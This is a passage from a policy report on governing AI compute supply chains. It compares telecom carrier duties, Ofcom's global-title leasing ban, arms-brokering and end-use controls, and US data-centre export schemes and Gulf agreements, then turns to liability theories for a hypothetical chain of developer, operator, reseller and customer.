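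In May 2026 the FCC proposed replacing the general duty to know an upstream carrier with specific checks. A carrier would have to collect the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of the upstream firm, obtain copies of its leaders' identity documents and speak to at least one of those leaders. It would also have to look for signs that the firm was a past offender operating under a new name, monitor its calls and refuse service if the evidence against it was strong enough. The proposal would drop the words "high volume", so that a carrier could no longer tolerate a small amount of illegal traffic. The base penalty for failing to make the checks would be $2,500 a call. Carriers that cut someone off on reasonable grounds would be protected from liability under FCC rules.

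The July proposals also dealt with offenders who return under new names. One Owl Telecom, for example, shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies the FCC had already ordered to stop. The FCC asked whether new firms should have to provide a bank's letter of credit, and whether it should ban individuals as well as companies. It also asked again what carriers have to know before it can punish them. In 2023 it had rejected penalties for carriers that "knew or should have known" a call was illegal, because it thought the standard unrealistic and feared disrupting the phone market.

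On 19 November 2026 the FCC tightened access to phone numbers. Internet phone companies now need new national-security certifications to get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the vote also barred several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access.

### Ofcom closes a resale channel

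Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, banned another kind of resale, in which some mobile operators rented network addresses called global titles to other companies. Operators create these addresses from their phone numbers. Mobile networks send each other messages to find a phone, deliver texts and connect calls, and each message carries a global title. Ofcom's *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2024) describes how a dishonest user could use a rented address to track people's locations or try to intercept their calls and messages. A foreign network that received a request from that address would see a British operator's number and might well answer.

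The industry had a code of conduct for leasing global titles, and some lessors had installed technical controls. In its final statement of April 2025, Ofcom concluded that neither had been effective and banned leasing. It also barred companies that receive numbers from an operator from using those numbers to create global titles. New leases became illegal immediately, and existing ones had to end by 22 April 2026. Commsrisk, a trade news site, reports extensions for virtual mobile operators moving to another arrangement and for services that connect devices.

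Ofcom had good reasons to be stricter than the FCC. Someone who gets a fraudulent call can complain, which gives investigators a call to trace, but someone whose phone is being secretly tracked is unaware of it and can't report it. Legitimate lessees could also make other arrangements within a year, whereas banning the resale of phone service would put thousands of companies out of business.

The ban burdens honest lessees and covers only British numbers. A surveillance company can still look for a lessor in another country, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged other governments to do the same.

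### Phone calls and rented compute

| | Phone calls | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Seconds or minutes | Often months or years |
| Number | Billions | Few large contracts |
| Who can report a problem | The person who answers | Often nobody outside the chain |
| Records | Every carrier logs the same number and time | Each firm has its own invoices, which may not match |
| Where the US can block | At the American network that receives the call | At the next delivery of chips |

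Tracing a phone call usually comes too late for the person who answered it, as it did in New Hampshire, and mainly protects people who might be called later. Tracing a compute rental could stop the rental while it is still under way. If a regulator asked O who was using a particular group of chips, O could name R, and R could name C. If O and R each had the 24-hour deadline that carriers have, the trace would take up to two days, and C's training run might have months left.

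For this to work, O and R would have to record the same thing, such as which machines each customer used and when. At present O may invoice R for a thousand chips for a month while R bills C by the hour, and nobody can match the two. The regulator would also need a reason to ask. Unlike a phone call, a rental has no recipient who could report it, so the first clue would have to come from an intelligence agency, an employee or another company in the chain. In this respect compute is closer to Ofcom's case than to the FCC's.

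Having a small number of large contracts makes it easier to check customers in advance. A carrier that handles millions of calls a day must rely on software and statistics, but an operator with five resellers can read each one's contracts and call their biggest customers. Under a rule like the FCC's, O would have to investigate R, and R would have to investigate C. Lingo's experience suggests that a long, friendly relationship between O and R should not count as evidence about C. A settlement like Lingo's would require O to vouch only for customers whose documents it had seen.

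Enforcement is much harder to copy. An illegal call to an American has to end on an American network, so the FCC can shut out a carrier anywhere in the world by ordering the companies it regulates to block that carrier's traffic. C's work, by contrast, runs entirely on O's machines in a third country. The US cloud proposal of 2024 would not have covered O either. The main American threat against O is to withhold the next shipment of chips, but C could finish its work on the chips O already has.

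## How arms-brokering law follows the middleman and the goods

Arms regulators can't block traffic at home as the FCC can, because exported weapons don't come back through the seller's country, and the person who arranged the sale may never have been there. Arms-exporting countries have dealt with this by requiring the middleman to get a licence, wherever the weapons are, and the buyer to accept conditions that still apply after delivery.

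### Licensing the middleman

Export laws were written for companies that send goods across a border, so they missed arms brokers. Many brokers never own the weapons they sell, and national laws therefore rarely recognised brokering as a separate activity (Small Arms Survey, 2004).

Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, describe a deal of this kind. A buyer in state A asks a broker in state B for weapons, and the broker arranges for a supplier in state C to ship them straight to A. Nothing enters or leaves B, so its customs officers have nothing to inspect. Alternatively, the broker might own the weapons and store them in C. A group of UN experts treated both arrangements as brokering in 2007, so that a broker could not escape the rules by buying the goods first.

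Four sets of rules now cover such deals:

| | Must brokers register? | Permission for each deal? | Deals arranged abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 129 | Yes, every year | Yes, for most foreign weapons and listed American ones | Covers Americans anywhere, and foreign companies they own or control |
| UK trade controls | Only to use a general licence | Yes, unless a general licence covers it | Covers British people and companies anywhere, except for the least sensitive weapons |
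| EU Common Position 2003/468 | Each state decides | Yes | Each state decides |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 10 | Suggested | Suggested | Not specified |

Part 129 of the US arms regulations has the widest definition of brokering. The State Department's *Registration and Licensing of Brokers* defines it as any action on behalf of another to facilitate the manufacture, export, import or transfer of a defence article, whether American or foreign. Arranging a lease counts, and a single deal is enough to make someone a broker. Brokers under foreign ownership or control must tell the department who ultimately owns them. Brokering requires prior approval for only a fairly short list of American weapons, because exporting American weapons already requires a licence.

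The definition covers few foreigners. In 2011 the State Department proposed to include foreigners abroad who acted for American companies, but 27 of the 31 parties that commented worried that its definitions were too broad. The department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) dropped the idea and limited registration to foreigners who are in the United States or are owned or controlled by Americans. The department expected about 1,300 foreign brokers to leave its register. R, the reseller in the invented chain, would not be a broker even if it sold missiles, unless Americans owned or controlled it.

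Part 129 also exempts firms that only finance, insure or transport weapons. A bank loses the exemption if it helps arrange the deal or holds title to the goods, even if it never has custody of them. A similar test for compute would exclude an ordinary lender but cover a financing company that owns the chips.

Nobody is exempt when an embargoed country is involved. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of brokering for such a country must tell the State Department immediately. A compute reseller that learns its customer has a Chinese parent appears to have no similar duty to tell BIS. Such a duty would reduce the advantage of staying silent, but it would also give careless resellers another reason not to ask who owns their customers.

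Britain sorts weapons into three categories, as the guidance page *Export controls* explains. Category A includes cluster munitions and torture equipment, category B includes small arms, missiles and tanks, and category C covers the rest of the military list. A person needs a licence to arrange a deal if they know, or have reason to believe, that it may move the goods from one foreign country to another. The rules for categories A and B also apply to British people and companies abroad, but those for category C apply only to what people do in Britain.

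Under the UK government's *Trade Controls*, a carrier that arranges a shipment of category B weapons between foreign countries needs a licence. If British law covers that carrier, a second carrier that only moves the goods for it does not need one. This puts the duty on the firm that arranged the shipment, which is the one most likely to know the customer.

Under EU rules from June 2003, member states must require a licence for each arms deal that brokers arrange on their territory, but may choose whether to keep a register of brokers. A British minister told Parliament that a register does not replace the licence (Hansard, 2003). Moreau (2010), in *Arms brokering controls*, urged governments to register brokers and to extend controls to transport, finance and brokers' activities abroad. Several governments had already adopted at least one of these measures voluntarily.

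### How many states regulate brokers

Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires each of its 116 parties to regulate brokering under its jurisdiction. It doesn't define brokering, and it mentions registration and written authorisation only as examples of possible measures. *National implementation of ATT* (2025), an extract from Giezendanner and colleagues' brief, reports that 70 parties had published a first report on how they apply the treaty, and 53 of them said they could regulate brokering. Those 53 are 46% of all parties, but the true share is probably higher because some parties report privately and others have passed laws since they reported. Control Arms (2026), a campaign group, still says that a significant number of parties have no brokering controls.

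Existing brokering laws also differ in how far they reach. Giezendanner and colleagues distinguish states that control brokering only on their own territory, states that also control certain deals their citizens make abroad, such as those with embargoed countries, and states that apply the same rules everywhere. At a treaty meeting in March 2026, Canada said that its controls apply at home and abroad, while Liberia's apply only within its borders. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records support at that meeting for covering anyone substantively involved in arranging a deal and leaving out purely administrative or logistical work. Several delegations warned against fixed lists of exempt lines of business, because a shipping company can also negotiate a sale.

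### Conditions that stay with the weapon

Suppose an American company sells armoured vehicles to a foreign defence ministry through a local dealer. The sale goes through these steps, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) describes:

1. The company registers with the State Department and applies for an export licence that names the dealer and the ministry.
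2. The company, the dealer and the ministry sign an end-user certificate, which states who will use the vehicles and where. The dealer and the ministry promise not to resell them or pass them on without the State Department's written consent.
3. Officials review the sale and may check the dealer and the ministry. They may also refer it to the Defense Department, and must notify Congress of certain sales. They then approve the licence, approve it with conditions, return the application or refuse it.
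4. The company ships the vehicles. The licence lasts up to four years.
5. Staff from the US embassy may visit to see whether the vehicles are there and secure.
6. If the ministry later wants to give some of the vehicles to a neighbouring country, it must ask the State Department first.

The dealer in the middle signs the same promise as the foreign ministry buying the weapons. Under a flow-down clause, by contrast, each firm is accountable only to the next firm in the chain, and the promise weakens as it is passed down. The State Department can't easily sue the ministry, but it can refuse future sales, spare parts and ammunition.

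### What American inspectors find

The checks in steps 3 and 5 belong to a programme called Blue Lantern. In the fiscal year 2025 the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a trade law firm's summary of the department's annual report. Officials closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% of them unfavourable, which is roughly 95. They gave these main reasons:

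| Reason | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about the party, or an unreliable party | 27 | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its receipt | 10 | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the party existed | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 reasons add up to 118, so some cases must have had more than one. In 2024, the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* counted 123 unfavourable cases out of 341, or 36%.

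Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which sales to check, so the sample leans towards suspicious ones and does not show that a quarter of American arms exports go astray. The fall from 36% to 27% could mean that buyers behaved better or that officials chose different cases. Regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but the region accounted for only 4% of new checks, or about 16.

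The number of checks is small for the size of the trade. The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of commercial arms sales that year. It also reviewed 173,514 matches between applications and its watch list, about 445 for every check it began. Many matches are presumably harmless, since different people share names, but the department must have relied on paperwork to review most of the others.

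### A certificate from Burkina Faso

In March 1999 a cargo plane delivered 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons to Burkina Faso. Ukraine had licensed the sale after receiving a certificate from Burkina Faso's defence ministry that named the country as the final destination. A United Nations panel of experts reported in December 2000 that most of the weapons had gone on to Liberia within days, in breach of a UN embargo. Most of them travelled on a jet owned by Leonid Minin, an Israeli businessman born in Ukraine.

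Each party to the sale had a different duty. The Ukrainian state exporter needed a licence and had one. The airline that flew the weapons from Ukraine had to take them to the destination listed in the papers, and it did. The buyer had promised to keep the weapons. If the panel was right, it broke that promise, but Ukraine's main remedy was to refuse the buyer's next order.

Italian police arrested Minin, the middleman, near Milan in August 2000, and prosecutors later charged him with arms trafficking. In 2002 Italy's highest court ruled that Italian courts had no jurisdiction, because the weapons had never passed through Italy.

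A law that covers the arranging of a deal avoids this problem. In 2012 a British court sentenced Gary Hyde, a firearms dealer, to seven years in prison for his part in moving about 80,000 guns from China to Nigeria without a licence. The guns never entered Britain. But such prosecutions are rare. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists two convictions between 2021 and 2025, both for exports.

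### Where the controls fail

Checking the signature on an end-user certificate can expose a forgery, but it can't show that a real official has signed a false promise. Brokers also use shell companies and complicated routes through countries with weak oversight, which makes the promise harder to verify. Checks after delivery are the main safeguard, but many governments do few of them. Chile told the treaty's working group that its own checks are limited.

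A broker can also avoid regulation by working from another country. Giezendanner and colleagues describe a citizen of state D who works from state B. If D's law stops at its border and B has no law on brokering, the broker needs nobody's permission, and both governments may be unaware of the deal. Extending D's law to its citizens abroad closes this gap legally, but sceptics answer that D has no police in B and that some constitutions don't allow such laws. Others point out that UN members must already enforce Security Council embargoes against their citizens abroad. Such a law has little effect while the broker stays in B, but it allows D to prosecute if the broker comes home.

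There are few inspectors, and they are sometimes far from the brokers they check. British officials made 383 compliance checks on licence holders in 2025, up from 270 the year before, and sent 66 warning letters. When brokers operate overseas, officials check them remotely by asking for a log of their deals and supporting papers. These logs are useful, but a dishonest broker can leave deals out.

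Governments may also be reluctant to punish allies. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by countries that had received American arms. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. The report found that the State Department investigated inconsistently and did not clearly record its conclusions. These cases concern arms that the US government supplied, not the commercial sales that Blue Lantern covers.

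GAO attributes much of this to missing guidance, and some of the 150 incidents may be trivial. But the record would look similar if officials wanted to avoid embarrassing allies, and the United States has military bases and joint operations in many of the countries it would have to accuse.

### Weapons, compute and weights

Conditions on weapons are hard to enforce because the seller hands over the goods once. Compute and weights differ from weapons in opposite directions:

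| | Can anyone stop its use after delivery? | What can an inspector check? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Slowly, if the seller withholds parts and ammunition | Whether it is still there |
| AI chip | Slowly, if the seller withholds more chips and support | Whether it is still there, but not easily who uses it remotely |
| Rented compute | Yes, the operator can stop it at once | The operator's accounts and usage records |
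| Copied weights | No | Very little, because a thief can hide a file anywhere |

Retransfer consent could therefore work better for rented compute than for weapons. O could require R to ask before giving a new customer access to a large block of chips, and could cut off access if R broke the rule. The State Department can't do this with an armoured vehicle. However, the power to cut off access belongs to O, not to the government that wants the rule. For weights, consent is useful only before the copy leaves. A breach would leave D worse off than Ukraine, because the buyer of a weapon eventually needs ammunition, while the holder of a copied model needs nothing more from its developer.

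### What chip rules have already borrowed

Chip controls already use several of these tools. The January 2026 rule on sales to China works like an extended end-user certificate, because the exporter must name the intended remote users. The rule also limits passing on the weights of models trained on the chips, which applies the idea of retransfer consent to something made with the goods. Section 744.24 treats a later Chinese customer as a new transfer. Government approval of particular data centres follows the same approach.

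BIS also carries out end-use checks. *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses* (Thompson Hine, 2025) describes an August 2025 law that requires a yearly report to Congress on licence applications for arms-embargoed countries and listed companies, including the date, place and result of any end-use check. An unlisted operator in a third country, such as O, would not appear in that report. In February 2025 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, deal with staff shortages and possibly conflicting duties in its monitoring of firearms exports. If the department lacks the staff to monitor firearms exports, it will probably also struggle to check who is logged in to chips abroad.

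Chip export rules have no register of middlemen like the one for arms brokers. Part 129 covers weapons and excludes arranging the export of goods that BIS controls, which include AI chips. The closest BIS rule forbids Americans anywhere from supporting certain activities, such as foreign weapons programmes or advanced chip production in China, without a licence. It doesn't generally cover selling compute, and it would not bind R if R were foreign.

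Copying Part 129 word for word would not be enough either. R buys compute from O and sells it in its own name, so it may not be acting "on behalf of another". The British wording, which covers anyone who supplies the goods or agrees to, would suit R better. The UN experts addressed the same gap by counting dealers as brokers. A law based on conduct would not cover L, the landlord, as long as it only rented out space, but would cover it if it started finding customers for O. R could still avoid such a law by moving to a country without one, as arms brokers do.

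## Approved operators, government agreements and the duties of host states

The United States has tried approving the operators of foreign data centres before they receive chips and asking their governments for assurances, much as an arms exporter can require the buyer's government to sign for the goods before they ship. Under this approach, O, the operator in the hypothetical chain, would know its duties before any chips arrived, and American officials would know who O's customers were.

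### The October 2024 scheme

For years BIS had run a "validated end-user" programme for China and India, which let approved companies receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. It added a version for data centres in October 2024, through the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Operators could apply from any country that needed a licence for advanced chips, except D:5 countries. An applicant had to give BIS:

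- a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this
- an account of its dealings with companies on US sanctions and export lists
- the security arrangements at each site, including which employees could enter or log in
- a plan showing how much compute each use needed and, for a cloud company, how it managed its tenants' identities
- a description of its network, the firms that served it and the checks on its suppliers

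Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application. They considered the host country's export controls and whether its government had given assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. A company that wanted approval therefore had to persuade its own government to approach Washington.

Successful applicants received a letter with conditions tailored to the risk. BIS's examples included barring people who worked for companies or countries of concern, admitting American inspectors, and capping the compute sold to such companies or countries. The rule did not specify a number for the cap.

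Approved operators also had to report twice a year. Under BIS's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, each report had to cover the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator was using its compute, and who its customers were. BIS could inspect the records on site and withdraw approval. At the end of 2025, it withdrew approval from three facilities in China under the older programme, according to Miller & Chevalier.

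The scheme required more of an operator than section 744.24 does, but it still fitted a chain of firms badly. O would have had to list R, the reseller, as a customer, but not R's own customers, though BIS could have added that as a condition. The regulation also let an approved data centre use the chips only at its "own facility", whereas companies in the older programme could also use a site under their "effective control". Taken literally, the narrower wording would exclude O, which rents its building from L. BIS may not have intended this, since so many operators rent.

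The conditions attached to the chips also bound an approved operator only while BIS required a licence for those chips. A government that relaxed its export rules to help sales could therefore accidentally release operators from their customer limits.

### Two classes of approved operator

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule divided the scheme in two:

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
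| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries | Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and D:5 countries |
| What it covered | Data centres in many countries | Data centres in one country |
| Limit on compute | At most 25% of the company's AI compute outside the trusted countries, and 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States | A fixed ceiling for each company, which the White House summarised as up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years |
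| Host government | No agreement needed in partner countries | Agreement with the United States required |

If either government ended such an agreement, the operator could lose its national status. The agreement gave the host state a real say, but it also made the operator's chip supply depend on diplomacy it did not control.

Both classes had to meet a common security baseline, due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS based it on the US government's standard for sensitive cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify each operator every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators had to record who held the chips in transit and report thefts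 within 30 days.

The staffing rules denied unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for a company based there needed extra vetting. Operators also had to report most ownership stakes held by such companies and stop depending on those companies' advanced chips and network equipment.

BIS required operators to keep the weights of the most capable models on devices that held no other organisation's data. It also required them to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to replace general access with a narrow, reviewed interface. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, so the limit of one megabyte a second in the earlier example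 would have triggered this requirement.

An approved operator needed permission to train a model of that class for a customer from outside the trusted countries, but could let such a customer run one. This limit is more precise than the one in section 744.24, which is based on the number of chips and treats training and running models alike. But it would have been harder to check, because the operator would have had to know what its customer was training.

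### What the November 2026 rule left

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge the risk themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO whether the press release announcing the change was a rule.

The November 2026 rescission ended the two classes, their ceilings and the baseline. It is less clear whether the original scheme, created by an earlier rule in 2024, survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to rescind the Diffusion Rule, which alone would leave the 2024 scheme in place. But Gayed reads the new text as removing the whole data-centre framework from the section that contained it. Operators would need confirmation from BIS before relying on the scheme. If the scheme is gone, the practical loss may be small, since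 BIS does not appear to have announced any data centre approved under it.

### The United Arab Emirates

American policy has since moved from a general scheme to agreements with particular governments, most of all the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The model for these agreements was a private deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud and had already promised to remove Chinese equipment. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and responsible use, which they had worked out with the American and UAE governments. Its text is not public. Microsoft later obtained licences for its own data centres in the UAE, including one in September 2025 for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s.

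In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a technology agreement and a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The largest known project there is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it. The governments said American cloud companies and other approved providers would be able to use the campus, subject to checks on their customers. They have not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell how far down the chain those checks must go.

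*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first phase, with two buildings and 200 megawatts, was complete by December 2026. If 72-chip Blackwell racks, each drawing roughly 130 kilowatts, used all of that power, the buildings would hold about 110,000 chips. A Chinese customer would exceed the limit in section 744.24 by using five of the roughly 1,500 racks, so the operators would have to watch for customers using very small shares of the site. Customers could also be anywhere. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE.

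BIS put part of the arrangement into law in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced chips still need a licence to go to the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list:

| Approved recipient | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No end date; state-owned companies and contractors excluded |
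| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |

To stay on the list after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must become American-headquartered companies or apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Moving the headquarters would bring the operator within easier reach of American subpoenas and prosecutors, which regulators lack with O, but the machines and the people who run them would stay the same. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which helped to review applications under the 2024 scheme, have no stated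 role.

The rule names the approved operators but does not set out security standards, staff vetting, customer lists or regular reports for them. The separate agreements may contain such terms. Licences can also carry conditions, but approved recipients no longer need a licence. The list probably does not cover the operators' customers either, because BIS has long held that renting out compute is not an export of the chip, though "end user" could in theory include a company that rents the chips.

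BIS cites its export control officer in the UAE as another safeguard and praises the country's own system of trade controls. Approval does not override BIS's rules on forbidden uses and users, so section 744.24 still applies. Oracle, like any other operator, would need a licence to rent five racks in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company. The UAE list therefore determines who may receive chips, but the law still leaves each operator to check its remote customers.

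### Saudi Arabia and the export of AI packages

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain plans to own and operate data centres itself and also to build them with American companies. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt site with xAI, which would use the capacity.

That month the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip. The approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. If each chip has a TPP of 40,000, each company's allowance is 1.4 billion, or about 117 times the limit in section 744.24.

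G42 has since joined the UAE list. The July rule lists no Saudi company, and the November rule keeps a licence requirement for the country group that has long included Saudi Arabia. Humain's supply therefore still seems to depend on licences, so American officials can reconsider the terms with each new application. This also leaves Humain less certain of its supply than G42, which can plan at least until April 2027.

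The American AI Exports Program is another way to settle roles in advance. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 to promote exports of complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. A group of companies proposes a package for a particular country or region and can receive government loans, guarantees or diplomatic help if officials select it. Each proposal must state which firms will build, own and operate the data centres, and the companies must follow export rules.

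This would require D and O to document the chain before any chips shipped. It would not settle who checks C, because the order's questions cover the firms that supply the package but not their customers. Officials could easily add a question about who checks C, and they would have more influence over a consortium that wants a loan than over an operator that already has its chips.

### What host states have done in their own law

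Host governments can also act without an agreement with the United States. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list that may be misused, and it was considering adding the chips to the list.

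The permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so it did not apply to Speedmatrix's reported rentals. Malaysia's later advice on hosting the Megaspeed companies was not binding. The simplest way for Malaysia to learn about remote users would be to require operators above a certain size to keep a list of their customers and resellers, as the American scheme of 2024 did.

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would ultimately receive the machines. The law minister said the servers, from Dell and Supermicro, had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips. The cases reportedly involved servers worth about $390 million.

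The prosecutors had to base the charges on the alleged lies because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls as its own law. A minister told Parliament that month that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them, though it expected companies to take them into account. If a supplier asks who will use the servers and the buyer lies, the buyer may have committed a crime in Singapore whatever American law requires. The same approach might work against C if it lied to R about its parent company, but not if R never asked.

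### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five where sales to almost every buyer already require a licence, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

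Import restrictions would be the most unusual of these. They could hurt a country's furniture makers or farmers because a data centre rented chips to the wrong customer. Such a wide threat gets ministers' attention, while an Entity List entry for one company may not. Malaysia's quick response in November suggests that such threats can work.

The summary of the rule does not define "tolerate". A strict official could apply the word to Malaysia's handling of Speedmatrix, while Malaysia could reply that the rentals were lawful under American rules at the time. BIS would get better results if it listed a few measures it expects from host governments, such as keeping a register of large operators and having the legal power to read their customer records. Without such a list, the easiest response for a host government is to discourage projects that might cause trouble, including harmless ones.

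### Acting on the developer instead

A government can also instruct the developer directly, rather than the host. On 12 June 2026, the United States imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and customers were without the models for nearly three weeks.

This approach is quick because the government has to find and instruct only one firm, which is in its own country. If Washington sent D such an order, D could switch off the model for O, R and C if it could still control the copy on O's machines, even if O had not checked R and R had not checked C.

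It is also indiscriminate, since Anthropic's American customers lost the models too. A developer whose platforms already recorded where each customer and its parent were based might have been able to comply more narrowly, which is a good reason to have those records before an emergency. An order to D would also not affect the chips that C rents from O, so C could keep running models with published weights or training its own.

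### The sovereignty objection

Third countries object that these measures let the United States govern companies and buildings on their territory. Section 744.24 can require a Malaysian operator to seek US permission before renting machines in Malaysia to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. Malaysia's parliament never voted on this, and the rental may be legal under Malaysian law. The staffing rules of January 2025 could also have conflicted with some countries' employment laws, which may bar firms from rejecting people because they once worked for a particular foreign company.

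American officials have accepted part of this argument. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, BIS complained in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster adds that partners and allies had protested against it. Yet eighteen months later the same administration singled out five countries for a licence requirement but exempted American companies operating there.

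Defenders reply that no country has a right to another's most advanced technology. Arms exporters attach conditions to weapons sales, and a buyer that dislikes the conditions can refuse. A government that wants the investment, power contracts and computing that come with American chips can accept American terms. The UAE did so openly, and defenders see its promises as an exercise of sovereignty.

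This reply is strong where a government agreed to known terms before delivery, but weaker where the terms changed afterwards, as they did for operators that had already bought chips to rent out. Governments also have less freedom to refuse than it seems, because a country that wants to host frontier models has few other suppliers. The Gulf governments consented to their agreements, but outsiders can't judge what they consented to while the conditions remain secret.

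A fair arrangement for O's country would let that country's officials inspect O and read its records, and pass on to the United States only what the agreed conditions require. The banks' rules on foreign accounts already rely on local supervisors in this way. The United States would have to trust those officials, and after Megaspeed it may also want to send its own inspectors. The 2024 scheme allowed for both by asking the host government for assurances and the operator for access.

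## Proposals for dividing responsibility, tested on one chain

Approving operators in advance determines who may receive chips, but not which firm should pay when something goes wrong further along the chain. Lawyers and economists had general answers to that question decades before companies began renting out AI chips.

### Who should answer, in theory

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, so liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the invented chain, R, the reseller, already deals with C, the customer, and might spend $500 checking who owns C. O, the operator, would have to get the documents through R and might spend $3,000. D, the developer, and L, the landlord, have no contact with C. On these made-up figures, the duty belongs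 to R.

The cheapest preventer is sometimes hard to identify, or may ignore the threat of a lawsuit because it has no money to lose. For these cases, Calabresi proposed putting the cost on the party that can most easily induce the cheapest preventer to act. O fits this description because it can refuse to rent to R until R has done its checks.

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalise a firm that did not commit an offence but could have stopped it by refusing to help. An accountant who signs off a company's false accounts is a typical example. He set four conditions:

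1. Ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can stop the wrongdoer reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging firm.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the offence at a reasonable cost.

American penalties can hardly deter a company in Shenzhen that hides behind C, and both O and R earn money from C's rent, so there is a case for making one of them a gatekeeper. R would be a poor choice, since C can easily find another reseller. O would be better, because far fewer firms run large numbers of advanced chips than could resell access to them.

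A firm that carefully chooses an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's mistakes, but some duties are non-delegable, which means the firm remains liable if the contractor performs them negligently. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a local council could be liable for a pupil's brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor, because the pupil was in the council's care and had no say in who taught her. That reasoning depends on an existing relationship between the defendant and the victim, so it would not help a stranger whom a thief attacks with D's stolen model. Legislators would have to create such a duty for model weights, as the EU did for banks that outsource their computer systems.

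### Five models

The simplest model makes the firm at the top answer for everything downstream, so the developer answers for its model and the chip supplier for its chips. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed holding developers strictly liable, which does not require proof of carelessness, and imposing punitive damages for risks so large that no company could pay for the harm afterwards. For chips, Egan and Heim cite Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection, who wanted the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers that accepted minimum standards for AI. The main argument for this model is that there are few such firms, the leading ones are mostly American, and they can afford to pay.

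Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for holding the operator responsible, because it controls the machines. Their 2024 proposal gives operators four roles:

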